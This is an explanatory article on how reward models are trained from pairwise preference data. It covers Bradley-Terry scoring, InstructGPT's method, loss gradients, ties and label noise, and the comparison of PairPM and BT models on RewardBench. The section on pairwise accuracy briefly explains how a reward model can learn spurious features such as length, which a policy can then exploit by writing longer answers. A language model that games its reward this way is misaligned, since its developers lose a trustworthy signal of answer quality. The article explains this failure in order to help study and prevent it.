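# Training reward models on pairwise preferences

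## What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that developers train to predict which of two answers people, or an AI judge, will prefer. They use it in the later stages of building a chatbot, after a language model has learned to continue text from very large collections of writing (pre-training) and, usually, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Neither stage provides a measure of how good a new answer is. The rules of chess provide such a measure for a chess program, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer is clear, correct and useful.

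In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the outputs that received high numbers. Normally the number comes from an environment, such as a game. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the reward model as taking the environment's role, except that developers first have to train it on human preferences. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

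The main reason not to ask people for scores directly is cost. A reward model trained on a fixed set of judgments can score any number of new responses. In *RLHF Workflow*, an open recipe for the procedure, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) generated 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, or nearly a million responses in total. They considered human labels on that scale out of reach for open-source developers and used a trained model instead.

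### One prompt, from label to training

In an invented example, a language model gives two answers to the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" Answer A explains in two sentences that the tree breaks down its green chlorophyll, and yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer show through. Answer B is five times as long, with bold headings and a bulleted list, and includes the false claim that frost dyes the leaf. An annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, called the label, make up a preference pair.

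The annotator could instead have rated each answer, say from 1 to 5. The usual reason for preferring comparisons, according to Dong and colleagues, is that people often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Ratings of single responses also cost more to collect at scale than comparisons, according to *IRPM* (2026), a paper on models that judge responses one at a time.

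Instead of using human annotators, developers can ask a language model to choose between the two answers, or have an existing preference model label the pairs, as Dong and colleagues did for the new pairs they generated during training. These labels are inexpensive, but they carry the judge's biases. If an AI judge favors bulleted lists, a reward model trained on its labels will probably favor them too.

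Next comes the reward model. The most common kind is the Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model, named after the two authors of a 1952 paper on ranking things by paired comparison. It reads the prompt together with one response and outputs one number, the score. Suppose it outputs 1.4 for answer A and, in a separate pass, 0.4 for answer B. The score gap is then 1, and the BT formula turns that gap into a probability:

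P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, which means the model predicts no preference between A and B. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.14), about 88%. If A scores one point below B, the probability for A is about 27%, which is 100% minus 73%. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probability to the choices the annotators made.

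The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would give the same prediction about the two answers. A score of 1.4 therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a rating of "4 out of 5". Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the comparisons also do not determine how scores for the leaves question relate to scores for a question about tax law.

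With the reward model trained, reinforcement learning can start. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years the standard choice was proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

average score − η × (divergence from the starting model)

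where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from where they began, and η sets the price of moving. Dong and colleagues present this penalty as a response to the imperfections of the BT model.

They also show that, at the optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(score gap/η). If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and η is 1, a score gap of 1 makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. With η at 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used in their own runs, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Actual training only approximates this optimum, so the figure should not be taken literally. Still, a modest score gap can almost completely change what the language model writes, including when the reward model mistakenly scores the worse answer higher.

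A simpler use, best-of-N, changes no weights in the language model. The language model writes N answers to the leaves question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The two uses can also be combined. Dong and colleagues took the best and worst of a batch of responses, as ranked by their reward model, and used them as a new preference pair for further training.

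### Comparisons or ratings, one response or two

The word "pairwise" often causes confusion in this literature because it can describe the labels or the model. A label may compare two responses or rate one. With either kind of label, a model may read one response at a time or two together. Three designs are in common use.

| Design | Label it learns from | What it reads | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
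| Pointwise regression | a rating of one response | prompt and one response | a predicted rating |
| BT reward model | a comparison of two responses | prompt and one response | a score |
| Pairwise preference model (PairPM) | a comparison of two responses | prompt and both responses | the probability that the first is preferred |

In pointwise regression, annotators might give answer A a 4 and answer B a 2, and the network learns to reproduce each rating without reference to the other answer. Developers can also use ratings to train a model that reads two responses together. They record which rating is higher, which turns the ratings into a comparison, so the result is an ordinary PairPM. Comparisons can't be converted back into ratings, because someone who knows only that A beat B can't tell whether A deserved a 5 or a 2.

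Most of the confusion concerns the BT reward model, which learns from pairs of responses but scores each response on its own. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore call it a "pointwise" reward model in *RRM*, although it needs no ratings. Opinions differ on whether converting comparisons into single scores is a strength. *IRPM* builds on this conversion because it lets developers use plentiful comparison data to train a model that judges responses individually. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, list reliance on the conversion among the limitations of current practice.

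A PairPM reads the question, answer A and answer B together and outputs a probability, perhaps 0.8, that A is the preferred answer. This probability usually comes from how strongly a language model favours the letter "A" over "B" as its next word. The model doesn't give A a score of its own, and it can't evaluate A without a second answer. This makes it awkward to use for reinforcement learning of the kind described above, because the objective requires one number per response.

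What the PairPM offers in exchange is freedom from the BT formula's assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of them:

- preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C;
- a single number per response determines them;
- only the difference between the two numbers affects the probability;
- each comparison is independent of the others, with no effect of who the annotator was.

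The same guide notes that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, annotators may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to a third answer C for clarity, and C to A for detail. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, but a PairPM can represent it. Liu and colleagues point out that the pairwise model includes the BT model as a special case, and they attribute the pairwise model's better results in earlier work to this flexibility. However, a PairPM that has no information about the annotator cannot model annotator effects either, so the fourth assumption remains a limitation.

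This flexibility can add computation in best-of-N. A BT reward model needs N scores for N candidates. A PairPM that compares every candidate with every other needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 answers, in line with the "nearly 5,000" that *IRPM* gives as an illustration. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) reduced this to N − 1 by shuffling the candidates, comparing the first two, and then comparing each winner with the next candidate. But this method again assumes that preferences are transitive. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on the shuffle.

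The abbreviation "PairPM" is fairly recent. In May 2024, RLHFlow, the project behind *RLHF Workflow*, announced training code for a pairwise preference model, stored in a folder called "pair-pm". The accompanying model and data are in RLHFlow's *PM-pair* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On the model's page, RLHFlow credits SLiC-HF, a 2023 paper from Google, with proposing the design. Srivastava and colleagues later used "PairPM" and "BT" as the two column headings in their results for Crome, their method for making reward models more robust. The heading likely comes from the folder name, but this is not certain. One connection is that Wei Xiong worked on both *RLHF Workflow* and *RRM*, the main method against which Srivastava and colleagues compare Crome.

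### Pairwise accuracy and what it can miss

Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs on which the model's preference matches the label. A BT reward model is correct on a pair when it gives the preferred response the higher score, and a PairPM is correct when it gives that response a probability above one half. RLHFlow's example code for a PairPM runs each pair in both orders, averages the two probabilities, and gives half credit for an exact tie. Random guessing gets 50%. Pairwise accuracy works for both designs, but it ignores how strongly the model prefers one response. Scoring the preferred response 0.01 higher counts as much as scoring it 5 higher, although reinforcement learning treats those two cases very differently.

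Much of the work on reward models reports pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark from 2024 with 2,985 prompts. Each prompt comes with one response that should win and one that should lose. The prompts fall into four categories: Chat (ordinary conversation), Chat-Hard (conversation with responses that are harder to tell apart), Safety (prompts where the model must recognise how to handle harmful requests), and Reasoning (mathematics and code).

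The categories differ a lot in difficulty, so an average can hide a low score in one of them. *RLHF Reward Modeling*, RLHFlow's code repository, reproduces a 2024 leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to act as a judge, scored 95.3% on Chat, 74.3% on Chat-Hard, 87.2% on Safety and 86.9% on Reasoning. The plain average of these four scores is 85.9, but the overall score on the leaderboard was 84.3 because it also included a group of older test sets at half weight. Srivastava and colleagues report the plain average, so a difference of a point or two between overall scores from different sources may come only from how they were averaged.

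A more serious weakness is that a model can get its pairs right by relying on spurious attributes, which are features that predict preference in the data without making a response better. Srivastava and colleagues contrast these with features that determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance to the question. They name length and formatting as typical spurious attributes, and add that the full list may be long and that nobody may know all of it. In practice, the effect of length is hard to separate from that of quality. A longer answer sometimes wins because it explains more, not because it is longer, but the label records only which answer won.

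Liu and colleagues describe a simple case in which the longer response wins in 80% of pairs. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and ignoring the prompt. Held-out pairs from the same source will not reveal the problem, because their lengths are skewed in the same way. The leaves question would reveal it, because a token counter scores the long answer about frost above the short correct one. Because of this error, the language model can earn more reward on any prompt during reinforcement learning by writing a longer response.

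## Fitting one score per response: InstructGPT and its predecessors

The BT formula comes from statistics and psychology and long predates reward models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of paired comparison. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, group it with the BT model because in both the outcome depends only on the difference between two hidden values. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model gives each item a positive strength. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. The score in a modern reward model is the logarithm of that strength, which turns the ratio into a difference. Chess players' Elo ratings follow the same rule on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

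Responses to a prompt are nearly always new texts, so developers need a network that computes a response's strength from its text. A chess federation can instead keep a table with one number per player, because the same players meet repeatedly.

### From video clips to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted a reward network for simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each and picked the better one, taking 3 to 5 seconds on average. The network assigned a reward to each moment, and the Bradley-Terry (BT) formula converted the difference between the clips' total rewards into the probability that the contractor would prefer the first clip. Between 15 minutes and 5 hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the original robot and game tasks, even though the system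 had no access to the true reward.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They built the reward model by adding a linear layer with a single output to a language model that could already write summaries, a design that BT reward models still use. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters against this reward model. People preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated reference summaries.

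Length was already a complication for Stiennon and colleagues. They kept only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length, but their models still learned to write longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length differences explained about a third of the advantage of human feedback over imitation.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, producing InstructGPT. Its reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The researchers replaced the final layer, which converts the network's internal representation of the text into next-word probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number. They used this one reward model to train language models of every size, up to 175 billion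 parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict preferences better, but its training was less stable.

To collect labels faster, InstructGPT had annotators rank 4 to 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Ranking also rules out cycles, so one score per response can always explain a single annotator's labels for a prompt.

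The pairs from one ranking overlap, so with 9 responses, each response appears in 8 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network updated on the same texts repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass. They therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. This also saves computation, because the network processes each of the 9 responses once instead of running separately for each of the 36 pairs. Lambert adds that without the averaging, a prompt with 9 responses would count six times as much as a prompt with 4. A batch held 64 prompts and so up to 2,304 pairs. Even then, a second pass over the data quickly made the reward model worse on held-out pairs, so they stopped after one.

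### The likelihood and its gradient

Fitting the network means choosing its weights so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For one preference pair, let d be the score of the winner minus the score of the loser. The BT model assigns probability σ(d) to the label. Multiplying these probabilities over all pairs gives the likelihood of the dataset (this treats the labels as independent, which the 36 pairs from one ranking certainly are not). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

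loss = − sum over pairs of log σ(d)

The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). The derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d is therefore −σ(d)(1 − σ(d))/σ(d), which simplifies to −(1 − σ(d)). Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with a force of

pull = 1 − σ(d)

In words, the pull is one minus the probability that the model gave to the response that actually won.

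| Score gap (winner − loser) | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The loss gradient is about seven times as large for a pair the model ranks badly wrong as for a pair it ranks correctly with a score gap of 2.

A network produces the scores, so training applies the pull by changing the network's weights. The last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's internal representation. The update to those weights is the difference between the two representations, winner minus loser, multiplied by the pull. A feature that is stronger in winners than in losers therefore gains weight, whether or not it was the reason they won.

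In the case from Liu and colleagues, the longer response wins 80% of pairs. If the model's only input is which response is longer, it learns to give the longer one a bonus of ln 4, about 1.39, because at that gap the predicted probability is exactly 80%. The upward gradient on the bonus from pairs that the longer response won, 0.8 × 0.2, then equals the downward gradient from the other pairs, 0.2 × 0.8. The fit is statistically correct, but the model has learned only to reward length.

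### A worked fit

Suppose several annotators compare three responses to one prompt. A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and A beats C in 9 of 10. Under the BT formula, the score gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so each of those gaps is ln 3, about 1.10. The odds are 9 to 1 for A over C, so that gap is ln 9, about 2.20.

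The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. It does here, because ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9. Setting C's score to 0 puts B at 1.10 and A at 2.20, and these scores reproduce all three rates exactly. The pulls also cancel. Between A and B, three wins pull with 0.25 each and one loss pulls back with 0.75. Between A and C, nine wins pull with 0.1 each and one loss pulls back with 0.9.

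If nobody had ever compared A with C, the fit to the other two pairs would still have predicted the 90%. This is the method's main attraction, since a few comparisons are enough to rank many responses. But it is a strong assumption that two of the rates determine the third. Suppose A had beaten C in only 6 of 10 comparisons. A would still usually beat B and C, and B would still usually beat C, so the data contain no cycle. Yet no three scores reproduce the rates of 75%, 75% and 60%. The best fit has gaps of about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.69, which wrongly predict rates of 59%, 59% and 67%.

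The compromise also depends on how often each pair was compared. If A and C were compared 100 times with the same 60% rate, the fit would move to about 61% for that pair and 55% for the other two.

### What the comparisons leave open

C's score of 0 in the worked fit was an arbitrary choice, because only the gaps count. The same choice arises separately for every prompt, since no preference pair spans two prompts. In general,

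new score = old score + c(prompt)

gives the same likelihood for any function c. The loss and the pairwise accuracy stay the same too.

All three projects fixed a zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero, and noted that the comparisons don't determine that average. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses written by their annotators. But shifting all scores by the same amount fixes only one constant, and leaves an unknown offset for each prompt. This was less of a problem for the video clips, which generally began from different situations in the game, so the contractors' choices linked those situations on one scale.

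A trained network still adds some offset to its scores for each prompt, which the labels don't constrain and which results from the network's starting weights and what it learned on other prompts. The offset is harmless for best-of-N, since all the candidates answer the same prompt, and it also cancels at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. It matters when a developer discards every training example below a fixed score, because the filter may remove good answers to one kind of question and keep poor answers to another.

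The size of the gap can be undetermined too. If A beats B in 4 of 4 comparisons, the likelihood is σ(d) to the fourth power, which keeps rising as the gap d grows. The gradient per comparison shrinks (0.007 at a gap of 5, 0.00005 at a gap of 10) but never reaches zero, so there is no best finite gap. This is common because preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, and a pair with one label has always gone one way. Other pairs that share the same weights limit the gap, as does stopping early. Penalties on large weights also help. Christiano and colleagues used one and adjusted it to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

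Xu and Kankanhalli show why poorly determined large gaps are a problem. In their example, relabeled here, two good responses D and E beat a bad response F 99% and 98% of the time. Two models trained on the same data learn slightly different rates for D against F, 98.01% and 99.99%, and their average losses on that pair differ by only about 0.03. But the prediction for D against E depends on the difference between two large gaps, and it is 50% for the first model and 99.5% for the second. (The paper prints 0.96 for the second figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.) Comparisons with a bad response therefore give the model very little information about which of two good responses is better, which is the choice best-of-N has to make.

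### Ties and mistaken labels

The BT formula has no outcome for a tie. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good and gave such pairs a target probability of one half. Training on a tied pair then pulls the two scores together, with a pull equal to the distance between the predicted probability and 50%. They excluded pairs that a contractor couldn't compare. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties between responses of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs from the training data, which discards the information that the two responses deserve the same score.

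A third option is to give ties a probability of their own. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, built on a 1967 proposal by Rao and Kupper, in which a response wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold α:

P(A preferred) = σ(d − α), P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α), and P(tie) is the remainder

With α = 1 and equal scores, each response wins 27% of the time and 46% of comparisons end in a tie. When the scores differ by 2, the tie rate falls to 22%. In training, a tied pair contributes no gradient if the scores are equal and otherwise moves them closer together.

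Guo and colleagues give an example of what happens without a tie option. In a popular dataset, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain the same facts in a different order and format. GPT-4 rated both 8.5, but the dataset records one as preferred. When the reward model scores them equally, the gradient of the ordinary BT loss with respect to the score difference still has magnitude 0.5, so training pushes the scores apart, and the model can learn only wording and format from the pair. Guo and colleagues tested their formula in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the BT formula to the language model's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model. DPO with their formula predicted preferences better than ordinary DPO on both test sets, and they suggest using the formula for reward models as well.

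The BT formula only partly accounts for mistaken labels. It allows for upsets between responses with similar scores but for almost none when the gap is large, whereas a tired annotator can click the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9σ(d) + 0.05 and caps it at 95%. For a label that contradicts a gap of 5, this reduces the size of the gradient from 0.99 to about 0.11. Label smoothing, a common alternative, replaces the target of 100% with, for example, 90%. The gradient is then zero at a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, and reverses beyond it, so gaps can't grow without limit.

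Disagreement among annotators also limits how accurately any reward model can predict their labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. If annotators judge independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that even a perfect model would match individual labels only 73% to 84% of the time. The limit is 73% if annotators always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 84% if all pairs are equally hard.

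### What the fit recovers when the assumption fails

The example with A beating C in 6 of 10 comparisons is a small case of a general result. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the actual probability that one response beats another in the data, without assuming that scores exist. They prove that minimising the BT loss finds the BT model closest to those probabilities. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often the dataset compares them. If the BT assumption holds and the network is flexible enough, the fit recovers the true probabilities. If the assumption fails, the fit is a compromise that depends partly on which pairs the developers collected.

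They also give a sufficient condition for the assumption to hold: for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more often the winning source produces it than the losing source does. This score may not measure quality. If the strong model uses bulleted lists more often than the weak one, lists will raise the score, and the BT assumption will still hold. The condition typically fails when someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one.

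Pukdee and colleagues tested this compromise on an artificial task with 16 items and known scores. They generated one set of preferences that follows the BT formula and another that violates it but has the same closest BT model, then trained small networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. The learned scores approached the intended ones in both settings, with the typical error falling from about 0.25 to 0.10 for the first set and to 0.07 for the second. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the BT assumption held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not. Most of those remaining 6.6 points come from the formula, so more data would not remove them.

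In a second experiment, Pukdee and colleagues used real preference data. They trained four linear scoring layers on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They measured accuracy and two quantities that their theory links to accuracy, margin and connectivity. The margin is the typical size of the score gaps. Connectivity is low when two scoring functions can nearly agree on all the training comparisons and still disagree about the test responses.

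| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but scores higher than the two safety-focused datasets. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its better connectivity with the general-purpose test questions, which seems plausible, though four datasets are too few to establish it. HH-RLHF has a larger margin and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but scores slightly lower, within the margin of error. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

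### How representation distance scales the update

The last-layer update has two factors, the pull and the difference between the two representations. The pull is meant to control how much the model learns from a pair, but *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) points out that the difference between the representations can outweigh it. For example, two pairs with a score gap of 0 both have a pull of 0.5. But if the representations are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other, the first pair changes the last layer ten times as much.

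Pairs whose two responses have similar representations produce smaller gradients. The network represents a refusal and a harmful answer very differently, but it represents two programs that differ only by one wrong line almost identically, even though the label is just as clear. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same score gap and found that gradient size still rose steadily with the distance between representations. On RewardBench, the Reasoning category had both the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

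The proportionality is exact only for the last layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound under a smoothness assumption, then use the distance as a proxy for the full effect. Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's distance. This gives more weight to close pairs and less to distant ones, while keeping the overall scale of the updates about the same.

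They trained two small base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, with and without the correction, and tuned the learning rate separately for the ordinary BT loss. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning, BT | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, BT | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
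| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

(For the second row the paper prints a BT average of 75.2, but its four category figures average 74.7.)

The theory predicts gains on Reasoning, and scores there rose by 3 to almost 8 points. Results in the other categories are mixed. In the last row, Chat fell from 86.0% to 83.8% and Safety from 89.9% to 88.8%. The gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback got about 40% on Chat-Hard with either loss, which is worse than guessing, so its errors there have little to do with the size of the updates.

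Clipping very large gradients, a simpler change than NormBT, raised that gemma model's Reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain. Label smoothing lowered it to 72.3%, which fits the theory, because smoothing weakens updates that were already small. Without NormBT's running average, Reasoning accuracy dropped to 65.0%, far below the accuracy with the ordinary BT loss.

The improvement was uneven on harder benchmarks. The average rose from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2, from 57.9% to 59.0% on RM-Bench and from 50.8% to 51.3% on Preference Proxy Evaluations. Xie and colleagues also ran best-of-N with up to about 400 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, and a larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses NormBT picked. The larger model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, which also supplied the smaller model's training pairs, so any bias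 in those labels would affect both.

NormBT in effect gives more weight to pairs that look alike. Weighting pairs differently doesn't change the ideal solution when the BT assumption holds and the network can represent the true scores. When the assumption fails, Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that the weights change which scores fit best, just as collecting more comparisons of some pairs and fewer of others would. NormBT's weighting is probably right for mathematics and code, where one wrong line can decide which response is better. But it would amplify the noise from pairs like the two answers about Ninette de Valois, where the label is close to arbitrary.

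## Reading both responses at once: the RLHFlow models

A pairwise preference model (PairPM) reads both responses at once, so if two programs differ by a single wrong line, it can compare them line by line. A Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model has to score the faulty program lower without seeing the correct one. In 2024, Dong and colleagues trained one model of each kind for the RLHFlow project, starting both from Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and using the same mixture of public preference data. This makes the comparison more direct than most.

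### From a preference pair to a probability

Dong and colleagues trained the BT model using InstructGPT's method. For the PairPM, they kept the language model's original output layer and rewrote every preference pair as a next-word prediction task.

A fixed template puts the prompt under the first heading, one response under "Response A" and the other under "Response B". The model must produce a single letter, A or B, for the preferred response. In the example about yellow leaves, the target is A if the short, correct answer comes first and B if it comes second. The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning on text, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right letter.

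Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first. If developers copied that order into the template, the target would always be A, and the model could get every training pair right without reading either response. Dong and colleagues therefore randomised the order so that a response's position doesn't predict the label.

At test time the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but only two of them matter. Suppose the short answer comes first, and the model gives 0.60 to the letter A, 0.15 to B and 0.25 to everything else. The preference probability is A's share of the two letters:

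P(first response preferred) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

A language model gets its token probabilities by exponentiating one number per token, the logit, and normalising. The share above therefore equals σ(logit of A − logit of B), and the PairPM ends in the same sigmoid as the BT model. They differ in what goes into it:

BT model: σ(s(first) − s(second))

PairPM: σ(h(first, second))

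Here s is a function of the prompt and one response, and h is a function of the prompt and both responses. The BT model is the special case in which h is the difference between two scores.

### The two models on RewardBench

Dong and colleagues tested both models on RewardBench, along with the same LLaMA model prompted to judge without preference training. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a plain average added.

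| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 70.7 |
| BT reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| PairPM | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 87.1 |

These figures are dated. A year later, Xu and colleagues described RewardBench as a relatively simple test set. The difference between the last two rows is still informative. Outside Reasoning, the designs are within two points of each other, and the BT model is ahead on Chat. On Reasoning, the PairPM's error rate is 5.3%, against 13.6% for the BT model. That category accounts for most of the gap in the averages.

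Reading both responses together may account for some of the 8.3 points. Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances between representations for pairs in that category, and a model that sees both programs can look for the line where they differ. But the two models also differed in other ways. The BT model had a new output layer to train from scratch, while the PairPM used the language model's existing one. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the BT model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the PairPM, and the batch sizes were different. With only one run of each, we can't tell how much of the 8.3 points comes from joint reading.

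Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the same difficulty in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Their preference models, which read both responses, matched about 70% to 90% of training labels. Language models of the same size, trained directly on the same pairs, peaked at around 70% when used as classifiers. The researchers suggested that reading both responses makes the prediction "more expressive", but added that a more careful test would have used a reward model that scores one response at a time.

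Data and base model probably matter more than the choice of design. An older BT model in the same comparison, built on LLaMA-2-13B with a smaller data mixture, scored 62.4% on Reasoning and 55.0% on Safety. The newer BT model scored 24 points higher on Reasoning and 33 higher on Safety.

### Two earlier rankers

The template came from work on summarisation. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected to train an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to read a post with two summaries and output A or B. It also trained a second T5 model of the same size to read one summary and output "Good" or "Bad", using the winner of each pair as a good example and the loser as a bad one. The model that read both summaries matched 73.23% of held-out labels, and the model that read one matched 71.34%.

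This result is weak evidence against BT models, because the Good/Bad model is not a BT model. It has to label a summary "Bad" even when that summary narrowly lost to an excellent one, whereas the BT loss requires only that the winner score higher than the loser. Zhao and colleagues note that both of their models were about as accurate as the 6-billion-parameter BT reward model of Stiennon and colleagues.

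Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the small difference in accuracy affected the language model. For each post, they sampled eight summaries, ranked them, and trained a 770-million-parameter model to make the winners more probable than the losers. People then compared the new summaries with those from Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF model. They preferred the new ones 66% of the time when the ranking model had chosen the training pairs, and 56% when the Good/Bad model had. Only the 66% result was statistically significant. The new summaries were also longer, at 37 to 38 words against 33, and their advantage largely disappeared once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length.

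A month after *SLiC-HF*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) also used joint reading in *LLM-Blender*, to choose the best answer from 11 open language models. They argued that good answers can differ so subtly that even people struggle to judge one without seeing the other. Their ranker is an encoder, a network that reads text but does not generate it. It takes in the prompt and two candidates and outputs a score for each candidate. Each score depends on both candidates, so A's score generally changes when A is paired with C instead of B. The first candidate's score minus the second's is the model's confidence that the first is better.

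The released version, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, works the same way. It has only 0.4 billion parameters, but Dong and colleagues report that another group trained a chatbot on its judgments and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.4% on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Dong and colleagues cite that result as a reason to trust a trained model in place of human annotators.

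### Preferences that go in a circle

A BT model can't represent circular preferences because it gives each response a single score. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 75% of comparisons, and the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair. The three score gaps around the circle (A minus B, B minus C, C minus A) always add up to zero, so their average is zero. The loss is a convex function of the gap, so the average loss over the three gaps can't be lower than the loss at a gap of zero. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, per comparison.

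A PairPM can output 75% for each pair. Its loss is then

−0.75 × ln 0.75 − 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 0.562

which is the lowest that any model can reach on labels this noisy. More data would not bring the BT model any closer to it.

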